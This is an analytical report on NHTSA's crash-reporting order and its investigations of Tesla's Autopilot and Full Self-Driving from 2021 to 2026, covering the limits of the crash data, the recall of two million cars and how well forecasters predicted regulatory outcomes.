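The change of administration is the most plausible explanation of why the order came when it did. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, and NHTSA issued the order 160 days later. NHTSA had held the same legal power throughout, and it had not required reports after the crashes in Mountain View and Delray Beach, which were more than two years old by June 2021, so neither the law nor the crashes alone explain the timing. In its announcement, NHTSA said that it wanted to increase transparency and identify safety problems quickly, so the link to the election is an inference from the dates. The growing number of Level 2 cars on the road may also have mattered.

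Issuing an order rather than a new safety standard also helped. A new standard can take NHTSA decades, but the order required companies to report any crash they heard about from ten days after they received it.

A change of administration may have prompted the order, but it survived the next one. The second Trump administration narrowed the order in April 2025, and in 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that a new government will repeal what its predecessor began, although this is only one case.

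The NTSB acknowledged that the order covered many elements of H-17-40 but did not regard it as a full answer to its recommendations. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) listed all three recommendations as closed after unacceptable action and replaced them with new ones. A forecaster who predicted in 2017 that NHTSA would make companies report driver-assistance crashes by the end of 2021 would have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that NHTSA would satisfy H-17-40.

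### Why Tesla files most of the reports

The NTSB counted the Level 2 crash reports that carmakers filed from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers filed fewer than 10 each, eight filed between 10 and 31 each, one filed 60 and one filed 99.

Other carmakers file few reports even though many of their cars have the technology. A study by NHTSA and nine carmakers other than Tesla found that 54% of those makers' 2023 models had lane centring, which always comes with adaptive cruise control. Together, the two features let a car operate at Level 2.

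Much of the gap comes from how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, a technique called telematics, which Tesla gave as its source for 83% of its reports. For the other companies, the share works out at roughly a quarter. A manufacturer without such a system has to wait for a customer, a lawyer or a journalist to tell it about a crash, and it has no duty to report a crash it never hears about. The law firm Foley & Lardner warned in *NHTSA First Report on Autonomous Driving Releases Data, Raises New Questions* that telematics skews the first figures, which NHTSA released in June 2022, because not every manufacturer uses it.

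Telematics probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Without the reports that Tesla attributed to telematics, about 415 would remain, still four times as many as any other carmaker filed. The rest of the gap may exist because Tesla's customers use the system for more miles, because its cars crash more often per mile, or because other makers are missing most of their crashes.

Ford's record shows how a company can miss reportable crashes. It learned of the San Antonio death nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency services but sent Ford no data showing that BlueCruise was on. Ford had not designed its telematics to find reportable crashes, and the data they sent did not include air bag deployment.

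Ford submitted 35 Level 2 crash reports over the whole period. NHTSA's website showed 31, probably because the agency decided that some of the crashes did not qualify. Of the 35 reports, 16 came from drivers or their representatives and at most two came from telematics.

The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash.

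The reports that companies do file also contain errors. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as driverless, or vice versa.

### Why the counts can't give a crash rate

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how risky a system is. For that, one also needs to know how far people drove with it switched on. The number of reports depends on three things:

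Reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

The public sees only the number of reports, which is not enough to work out the crash rate. Take two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 2,000 million | 20 million |
| Reports | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 100% | 25% |
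| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Company A could file 50 times as many reports as Company B even if Company B's cars crashed eight times as often per mile, provided Company A's cars drove 400 times as many miles. With different mileages, the same report counts could produce the opposite ranking. NHTSA's 2017 claim that Autosteer cut crash rates by 40% came from mileage errors. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the general order, although the NTSB had asked for it in recommendation H-17-40.

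Groups with different interests agree on this problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, argues in *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* that the incident data alone cannot establish how safe these systems are compared with conventional driving. The IIHS wants NHTSA to require standardized reporting of miles travelled.

Researchers can work around the missing mileage data by using other sources. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW vehicles that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The Level 2 vehicles did not have lower crash rates. This is better evidence about whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes than any ranking of companies by number of reports, though the study covers only two makers and no models newer than 2019.

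### What cars record

A company can report only what its cars recorded or what someone told it. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed around the time of a crash. Federal rules do not require these recorders to capture whether a Level 2 system was on. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from twice a second to ten times, but it added nothing about automation.

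The transport department and NHTSA's agenda for autumn 2024 included an early-stage proposal to add data for assessing the safety of partial automation. NHTSA dropped the proposal in 2025. It had not yet published a draft rule, so the change would still have been years away.

When a Ford crashed in San Antonio, its BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and its telematics data stopped five and a half minutes earlier. In the Philadelphia Ford crash, the module stored only the last two seconds. The NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. The "engaged" entry in a federal crash report therefore usually rests on the manufacturer's own data.

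The European Union has gone further, by the NTSB's account. It has required recorders that store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, in new car models since July 2022 and in every new passenger car since July 2024. The rule does not name partial automation, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so in practice it also captures Level 2 use. In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars record when the system was available and on, what alerts it gave and any faults.

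### What the public can't read

NHTSA publishes most of each report but lets companies claim three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Since 2023 NHTSA has told companies to keep these claims narrow.

Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds all three fields on nearly every report, and the narrative on 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. NHTSA's investigators can still read the full reports, so the redactions mainly hinder outsiders who want to check what officials know or predict what they will do.

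Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, has tried to fill the gap by matching reports to fatal crashes in the local news. The unredacted fields include the city, the model of car and the time of the crash, which Lambert converts to local time and compares with the police account. Lambert and other journalists have also reported on particular crashes in the redacted records:

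- In September 2026 Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two deaths in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. The company redacted the reasons.
- In October Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported on a crash that killed a school board member on Route 55.
- In November Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that a continuing investigation had identified three more deaths.

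Such reports establish that Tesla told the government its system was "engaged", but since 2023 that word has included any attempt to switch the system on in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the car rejected it. A driver could also have switched the system off 20 seconds before impact. Tesla withholds the narrative, which might show which of these happened and could count in the company's favor as well as against it.

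The totals also differ. Lambert counted nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes by September 2026, while the NTSB counted 2,439 through the end of 2025. The extra eight months and differences in how each handled updated versions of the same report may partly explain the gap. In May 2026 NHTSA expected about 3,700 new Level 2 reports a year from all companies, a figure it had called a high-end estimate. A forecast of the number of reports would need to name the data file and the date of the count.

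### The case for lighter reporting

Companies objected most to the one-day deadline. They told NHTSA that it forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, made errors more likely and brought the agency little benefit. NHTSA accepted much of this in 2025. Its officials often took several days to follow up on a report, and most companies contacted them directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It estimates that companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

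The argument is convincing on deadlines and duplicates, because NHTSA still gets the information. It is weaker for Level 2 crashes that end only in a tow, which the order no longer requires companies to report. The agency says that driverless cars warrant closer oversight because their automation controls more of the driving. But a Level 2 car that steers into a guardrail without hurting anyone may have the same fault as one that later kills somebody. NHTSA wrote in 2021 and 2023 that the search for defects "should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur", but it left that passage out of the 2025 order.

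The cost of reporting is also modest. NHTSA estimates it at about $2.4 million a year in labor, including reports on driverless vehicles, or an average of about $22,000 per company.

Peter Simshauser signed the 2025 order as NHTSA's chief counsel. He had been listed among the recipients of the 2021 order as general counsel of Motional, a driverless-car company. NHTSA has given practical reasons for the changes, and his earlier job does not show that industry wrote them.

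Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the Ford crashes and argues that a manufacturer able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to look for crashes and report them. At present, a company that monitors its cars closely takes on more reporting work and looks worse in the published totals. The proposal would reduce that disadvantage, but it would not supply the missing mileage data.

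NHTSA received 14 comments on its 2026 plan to continue the reports. Most supported an extension, and many proposed changes. In May, eight weeks after the NTSB published its criticisms, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. The 2025 version expires after three years, so NHTSA must renew or replace it by April 2028 for the reports to continue.

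## 2021 to 2024: the Autopilot investigation and the two-million-car recall

Six weeks after it ordered companies to report crashes, NHTSA opened its first defect investigation of Autopilot since the Williston case. This one ended with a recall of more than two million Teslas.

| Date | Step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens preliminary evaluation PE21-020 | 0 |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to engineering analysis EA22-002 | 299 |
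| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA begins presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla | 794 |
| 5 December 2023 | Tesla decides to recall the cars | 844 |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files recall 23V-838 | 851 |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the analysis and opens recall query RQ24-009 | 986 |

### Eleven crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes in which a Tesla hit at least one stopped emergency vehicle. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes that crews had marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every case, Autopilot or its cruise control was on as the car approached. The investigation covered an estimated 765,000 cars, which Krisher (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*, described as almost every car Tesla had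 sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year.

The earliest of the 11 crashes happened in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, 1,299 days before NHTSA opened the case. The latest happened in San Diego, 34 days before it opened. NHTSA later attributed its decision to "an accumulation of crashes", so measuring the lag from any one crash would be somewhat arbitrary. The agency's interest also predated the general order, since officials had sent Tesla a request for information on 19 April 2021.

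While the case was open, Tesla sent out a software update meant to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall. On 12 October NHTSA demanded information about the update, and an official reminded the company of its duty to recall defective cars. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, argued that the update was a proactive improvement rather than a response to a defect. It added that crashes with stationary emergency vehicles had caused about 8,000 injuries, according to the Government Accountability Office, and that Autopilot was involved in only a very small fraction of those crashes.

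### Drivers who had obeyed the car

By June 2022 NHTSA had dropped one of the original crashes, in which the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in these 16 cases, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, on average. Where investigators had video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

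Eleven of the cars had recorded more detailed data. None of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, though all had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

Most of these drivers had apparently done what the car required and still crashed. This undermined NHTSA's 2017 conclusion that Tesla's warnings dealt with the risk of inattention, and it supported the NTSB's criticism of steering-wheel checks.

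NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of all kinds and set aside 85 of them because something outside the car had caused the crash or there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver reacted too little or not at all. In about a quarter, the driver was using the system in conditions where Tesla's manual warned that it might not work well, such as on roads with junctions or in rain and snow. NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It had claimed the power to act on this principle in 2016 and was now using the principle to build a case.

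### What the 956 crashes showed

The review eventually covered 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators studied 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in depth, using video, crash recorders and the cars' data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's reports under the general order and had video and logs for only some. The second group is therefore weaker evidence, though NHTSA drew similar conclusions from it.

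Investigators set aside 489 crashes. In most of these, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the data were insufficient. Another 75 of the 489 involved the beta version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. Investigators sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 | 14 |
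| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the steering | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, reports 54 injuries. This total is probably too low, because the more detailed document attributes 53 injuries to the first batch of crashes and gives no injury figures for the 216 relevant crashes in the second.

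All the deaths were in the frontal group, which included the crashes into emergency vehicles. NHTSA wrote that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid these collisions or make them less severe. It could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them:

- ten seconds or more in 19 crashes
- five to ten seconds in 40
- two to five seconds in 42
- less than two seconds in eight

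For the last eight, NHTSA argued only that a prompt reaction could have reduced the harm. It had data on the driver's response for 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

One of the deaths closely resembled Joshua Brown's. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

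The second group of crashes happened because turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left Autopilot's cruise control on. The car kept its speed while nobody was steering, and a driver who hadn't noticed could drift off the road. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in depth, and 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer.

These figures do not show whether Teslas crash more often with Autopilot on than off. NHTSA acknowledged that it did not know the crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to American police. The agency relied instead on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long a hazard was visible and what the driver did. Those circumstances are reasonable evidence that the system let people stop paying attention. They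 do not contradict Tesla's long-standing claim that Autopilot saves lives overall, because a system could prevent many crashes and still have a defect that causes others.

### Why NHTSA blamed the design

Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but it only weakly checked whether they were watching the road. NHTSA concluded that this mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do, leading to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

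NHTSA investigators compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems they tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticized the name "Autopilot", which it had treated as outside the scope of the Williston case, and noted that competitors generally used words like "assist" and "team".

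In 2017, comparison with competitors had helped Tesla because its emergency braking was typical of the industry. This time, NHTSA called the company "an industry outlier". The agency had become much more willing to treat inattention as a design problem, but it still judged cars against their rivals. It remains unclear whether NHTSA would find a defect in a weakness that every manufacturer shared.

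### How Tesla came to file the recall

From 16 October to 4 December 2023, officials met Tesla several times to discuss their tentative conclusions. They told the company they expected a voluntary recall, and Tesla proposed software changes. On 5 December, Tesla decided to recall the cars, and it filed the recall five working days later, the latest the law allows.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It described the defect in cautious terms, saying that in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also stressed that the driver remains responsible for the car. On its web page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla answers "Yes" to the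 question of whether an affected car is safe to drive, then warns about misuse.

NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion", which is true of the wording of the defect but leaves out the company's disagreement. Because Tesla filed voluntarily, NHTSA never had to formally decide that a defect existed or defend its theory of foreseeable misuse in court.

Tesla had recalled driver-assistance software before. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars because the Full Self-Driving beta could roll through stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 because the beta could behave unsafely around junctions. The company fixed both problems with over-the-air updates, so by late 2023 there was a clear precedent for what an Autopilot recall would look like.

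### What the update changed

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, including every American Tesla with any version of Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, breaks the remedy into five parts:

| Problem | What the update added | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the steering has switched off | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull; overriding the steering then cancels cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
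| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Drivers can still use Autopilot on these roads |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed the sensitivity of this check |
| Drivers stop watching during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Applies only after repeated lapses |
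| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The remedy did not disable Autosteer or restrict it to the highways Tesla says it was designed for. The NTSB had asked carmakers for such a restriction after the Williston crash. None of the five changes addressed the resistance in the steering or the name Autopilot. Because the remedy was an over-the-air update, it also couldn't add a cabin camera to older cars.

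The remedy included nothing specifically for cars that lose grip on wet roads, a problem Tesla addressed in a separate update outside the recall. This may explain why the published crash totals differ. In December 2023, NHTSA said it had focused on 322 crashes, according to Digital Dealer. That is the sum of the frontal collisions and the inadvertent switch-offs. The total of 467, published the following April, also includes the 145 low-traction crashes.

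Tesla sent the software first to cars with a cabin camera and newer Tesla computers, then to the rest. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, had the remedy by the end of March 2024, and 2,007,492, or 99%, by the end of 2025. A car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if its driver never turns on the optional setting.

### Doubts about the remedy

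NHTSA opened a recall query the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an inadvertent override. The agency listed no deaths or injuries among them.

Those 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether it helped. In the second batch of the earlier review, the same three types of crash had occurred about 17 times a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be a much lower rate, but the comparison is unreliable because many cars received the update partway through that period and NHTSA's count was preliminary.

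The agency's own tests raised a more direct doubt, because engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was obscured. *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reported this result as applying to the warnings in general, but in the letter NHTSA limited it to tests with the camera obscured. The engineers also found that a driver could change the optional single-pull setting while the car was moving.

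On 6 May 2024 NHTSA demanded that Tesla provide the information it needed to judge the remedy. It asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, listed separately for cars with and without the recall update, and for the number of drivers who had turned on the single-pull setting. It also asked why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall, one for wet roads and one for collisions in high-speed turn lanes. Tesla faced fines of up to $135.8 million if it did not respond by 1 July, according to NBC Connecticut's *Tesla must provide NHTSA with Autopilot recall data by July*.

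Tesla sent its first answers on the day they were due. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) shows that the company requested confidential treatment for the whole response, so there is no public version and outsiders can't calculate whether the crash rate fell. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August for seven of the remaining answers.

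The query appears to be unresolved. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's records from March 2026 or later, still lists it as open. If it is still open in December 2026, it has lasted more than 31 months, almost as long as the investigation that led to the recall. Even the agency's newer, longer target for a recall query is only eight months.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". He told Krisher he struggled to believe that Tesla had done much analysis before making the changes, and was baffled that it would leave part of a remedy switched off. NHTSA's letter supports him on the optional setting. His view of Tesla's motives is harder to check because the company's explanation is confidential.

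Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said that once a car takes over the steering, people tend to rely on it too much, and that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. She said "all the driver monitoring technologies in the world" will not force people to pay attention. If she is right, better alerts could reduce these crashes but not end them, and NHTSA would have to consider limiting where or how the system works.

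### What people had predicted

A forecaster in August 2021 could reasonably have started from even odds of a recall, since roughly half of NHTSA investigations lead to one, according to RecallCheck. The Williston case was a reason to lower that estimate, and the number of similar crashes was a reason to raise it.

Teslarati's argument that the 2021 update was not a fix for a defect implied that Tesla owed no recall, but the site did not predict how the case would end. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* described a recall as possible without estimating its likelihood. Fortune (2022) came closest to giving a deadline, reporting that in most cases NHTSA decides within a year of this stage whether to seek a recall or close the case. That would have meant a decision by June 2023. Tesla filed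 the recall 552 days after the upgrade, about six months past that date.

A forecast of a recall would have been right, but a forecast that NHTSA would order one or force Tesla to switch Autopilot off would have been wrong. In May 2024, after the recall, safety experts told Krisher that NHTSA could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force the company to disable it until it was fixed. They gave no probabilities or dates, and the query has not publicly led to any of the three. Koopman also warned that other carmakers would start offering inadequate remedies unless NHTSA responded forcefully, but he set no deadline, so his warning can't yet be scored.

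## 2024 to 2026: investigations of Full Self-Driving under a deregulating government

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system. It can follow a route on highways and through city streets and junctions, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. Less than three weeks later, Donald Trump won the presidential election. He then chose Elon Musk, his largest donor and Tesla's chief executive, to help cut federal regulation and spending.

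### What people predicted after the election

The boldest forecast was a headline of 13 November 2024, CleanTechnica's *Trump & Musk Will Quash NHTSA Investigation Of Tesla Full Self Driving* (2024). Figures in the article pointed to a milder result. NHTSA had opened 155 defect investigations under Joe Biden by then, and 135 during Trump's first term. Twelve of the 155 concerned Tesla, fewer than Ford, Stellantis or Honda. NHTSA had therefore kept opening cases during Trump's first term, at a somewhat lower rate. But the earlier figures were an imperfect guide, because no carmaker's chief executive had held a position comparable to Musk's in Trump's first government.

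Sean Duffy, Trump's nominee for transportation secretary, gave the clearest statement on the other side. At his Senate hearing on 15 January 2025, Senator Ed Markey asked if he would let NHTSA follow the evidence regardless of political pressure. Duffy replied, "I will let NHTSA do their investigation" (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump USDOT nominee says Tesla safety probe will continue*). He needed senators' votes, so his promise is weaker evidence than a disinterested forecast.

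In February 2025, when NHTSA had six pending investigations of Tesla's self-driving technology, *Here are all the ways Tesla could benefit* (Kindy and Slodysko, 2025) collected several predictions. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the agency, said, "They will all be gone." Daniel Ives, a Wall Street analyst, expected the "defanging" of the regulators that had held Tesla back. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, thought some investigations might continue but recalls would become less likely.

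Tesla's recalls had all been voluntary, and carmakers usually file recalls to avoid public hearings on a defect. Brooks thought a company would have much less reason to file if new leaders at NHTSA made it clear that they would never hold such a hearing. Ending an investigation would be even easier, because an agency's leaders can do it overnight and nobody can challenge the decision in court, according to Kindy and Slodysko.

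None of these people gave a probability or a firm deadline. CleanTechnica also reported a prediction by Anthony Scaramucci, a former White House aide, that Musk and Trump would eventually fall out. The two fell out publicly in June 2025, shortly after Musk left the government. Anyone who explains later events by Musk's influence has to take that break into account.

The main FSD cases and two related ones stood as follows in early December 2026:

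| Subject | Opened | President at the time | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | 2022 | Biden | Closed in July 2026 without a recall |
| FSD in low visibility | 17 October 2024 | Biden | Engineering analysis since 18 March 2026 |
| Remote summoning | January 2025 | Biden | Closed in April 2026 without a recall |
| FSD traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | Trump | Preliminary evaluation |

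### Cameras that can't see

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. A driver who knows that glare has blinded the cameras can take over, but if the software misses the problem, the car keeps driving and the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong.

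NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare and dust or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

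The one known death occurred on 28 November 2023, when a Tesla struck a woman in Arizona who had stopped on a freeway to help after another crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an improved detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had counted. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

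News reports give several different crash totals for this case. They mostly fit together once it is clear what each number counts:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | Crashes that led NHTSA to open the case in October 2024 |
| 9 | Crashes in the file by March 2026: seven with reports under the general order and two from Tesla's answers |
| 6 | More recent incidents that NHTSA was still reviewing, which are not among the nine |

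It is unclear how many of the nine crashes hurt or killed someone. Sriram and Shepardson reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes, which suggests three. NHTSA's companion document of the same title (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, lists two "injury incidents" but only one person injured and one killed. Most likely, NHTSA counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, which would mean the total was two.

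The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data and in how it labeled crashes had kept it from identifying them consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office also wrote to NHTSA that Tesla receives no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's transmitter, so the worst crashes may be the easiest to miss.

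The number of cars under investigation rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 when NHTSA upgraded the case. The first figure includes cars only up to the 2024 model year, while the second includes cars up to 2026, so the increase does not necessarily mean that officials had found the fault in more designs.

### Whether Tesla was "one step away" from a recall

After the upgrade, Electrek reported that an engineering analysis is the last stage of investigation before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The article's headline, which many owners will have seen, was *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It left out the possibility that NHTSA would close the case, and the formal decisions the agency must make before it can compel a company to do anything.

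No recall had followed by early December 2026, 262 days into the engineering analysis. That doesn't show the headline was wrong, because it set no deadline. NHTSA aims to complete this stage within 18 months, which would be September 2027. In the Autopilot case, Tesla filed its recall 552 days into the engineering analysis, and the same interval here would also end that month.

The latest official step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part demand for information sent on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. The request asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and demands the emails, test records and reports behind it. NHTSA considered the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

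NHTSA also wanted to know what studies Tesla had done before it changed its "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less, but it is also easier to overlook.

Officials also listed 15 public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, he shared a video of a driver making espresso at the wheel. An NHTSA official had emailed Tesla with the same concern about seven posts in May 2024, under Biden. The agency's scrutiny of Tesla's marketing has therefore continued under Trump and become more detailed.

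Two of the requests bear directly on a possible recall. Tesla must say whether it intends to file a recall for each relevant software change and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. It must also supply monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, which would let NHTSA compare crash rates in a way the public reports do not allow. If Tesla fails to answer, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million.

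### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, nearly nine months into Trump's term, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD driving through red lights, turning into oncoming lanes and going straight from lanes marked for turning. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. The low-visibility case is a separate investigation of a different alleged defect, although NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) describes it as an expansion of this one.

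In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Some of the cars had stopped completely at the light before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but that doesn't show whether the software can make the same mistake elsewhere.

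The Autopilot recall was mostly about drivers who had time to react but didn't. Here, officials are asking whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't stop it. NHTSA accepts that a driver using a Level 2 system remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. But if a car stops at a red light and then starts moving without warning, the driver may have only a moment to notice and brake. Evidence that attentive drivers had too little time to react would weaken Tesla's usual argument that the driver should have been supervising.

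By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Electrek reported that Tesla received several extensions to its deadline. No later official step in the case is publicly known, and the eight-month target passed in June 2026.

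A crash on 6 July 2025 in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, might have made the file look more serious if it had been included. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, 82, who was turning left in a Honda. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The public version does not specify whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, so it is unclear whether the crash belongs in this investigation.

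### The cases that ended without a recall

Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move a parked Tesla with a phone app. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, after four reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles. It had 159 reports by the time it closed the case in April 2026. In two of the incidents, snow blocked the cameras and the cars clipped vehicles in neighboring parking spaces.

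NHTSA dropped the summoning case because of "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", according to NTD. Only a tiny fraction of summoning sessions led to an incident, and none caused an injury or set off an air bag. Tesla had also sent out six software updates to improve how its cars detect blocked cameras. NHTSA usually weighs frequency against severity, which explains why it dropped this case, with 159 reports of mostly minor damage, a few weeks after it upgraded one with nine crashes, one of them fatal.

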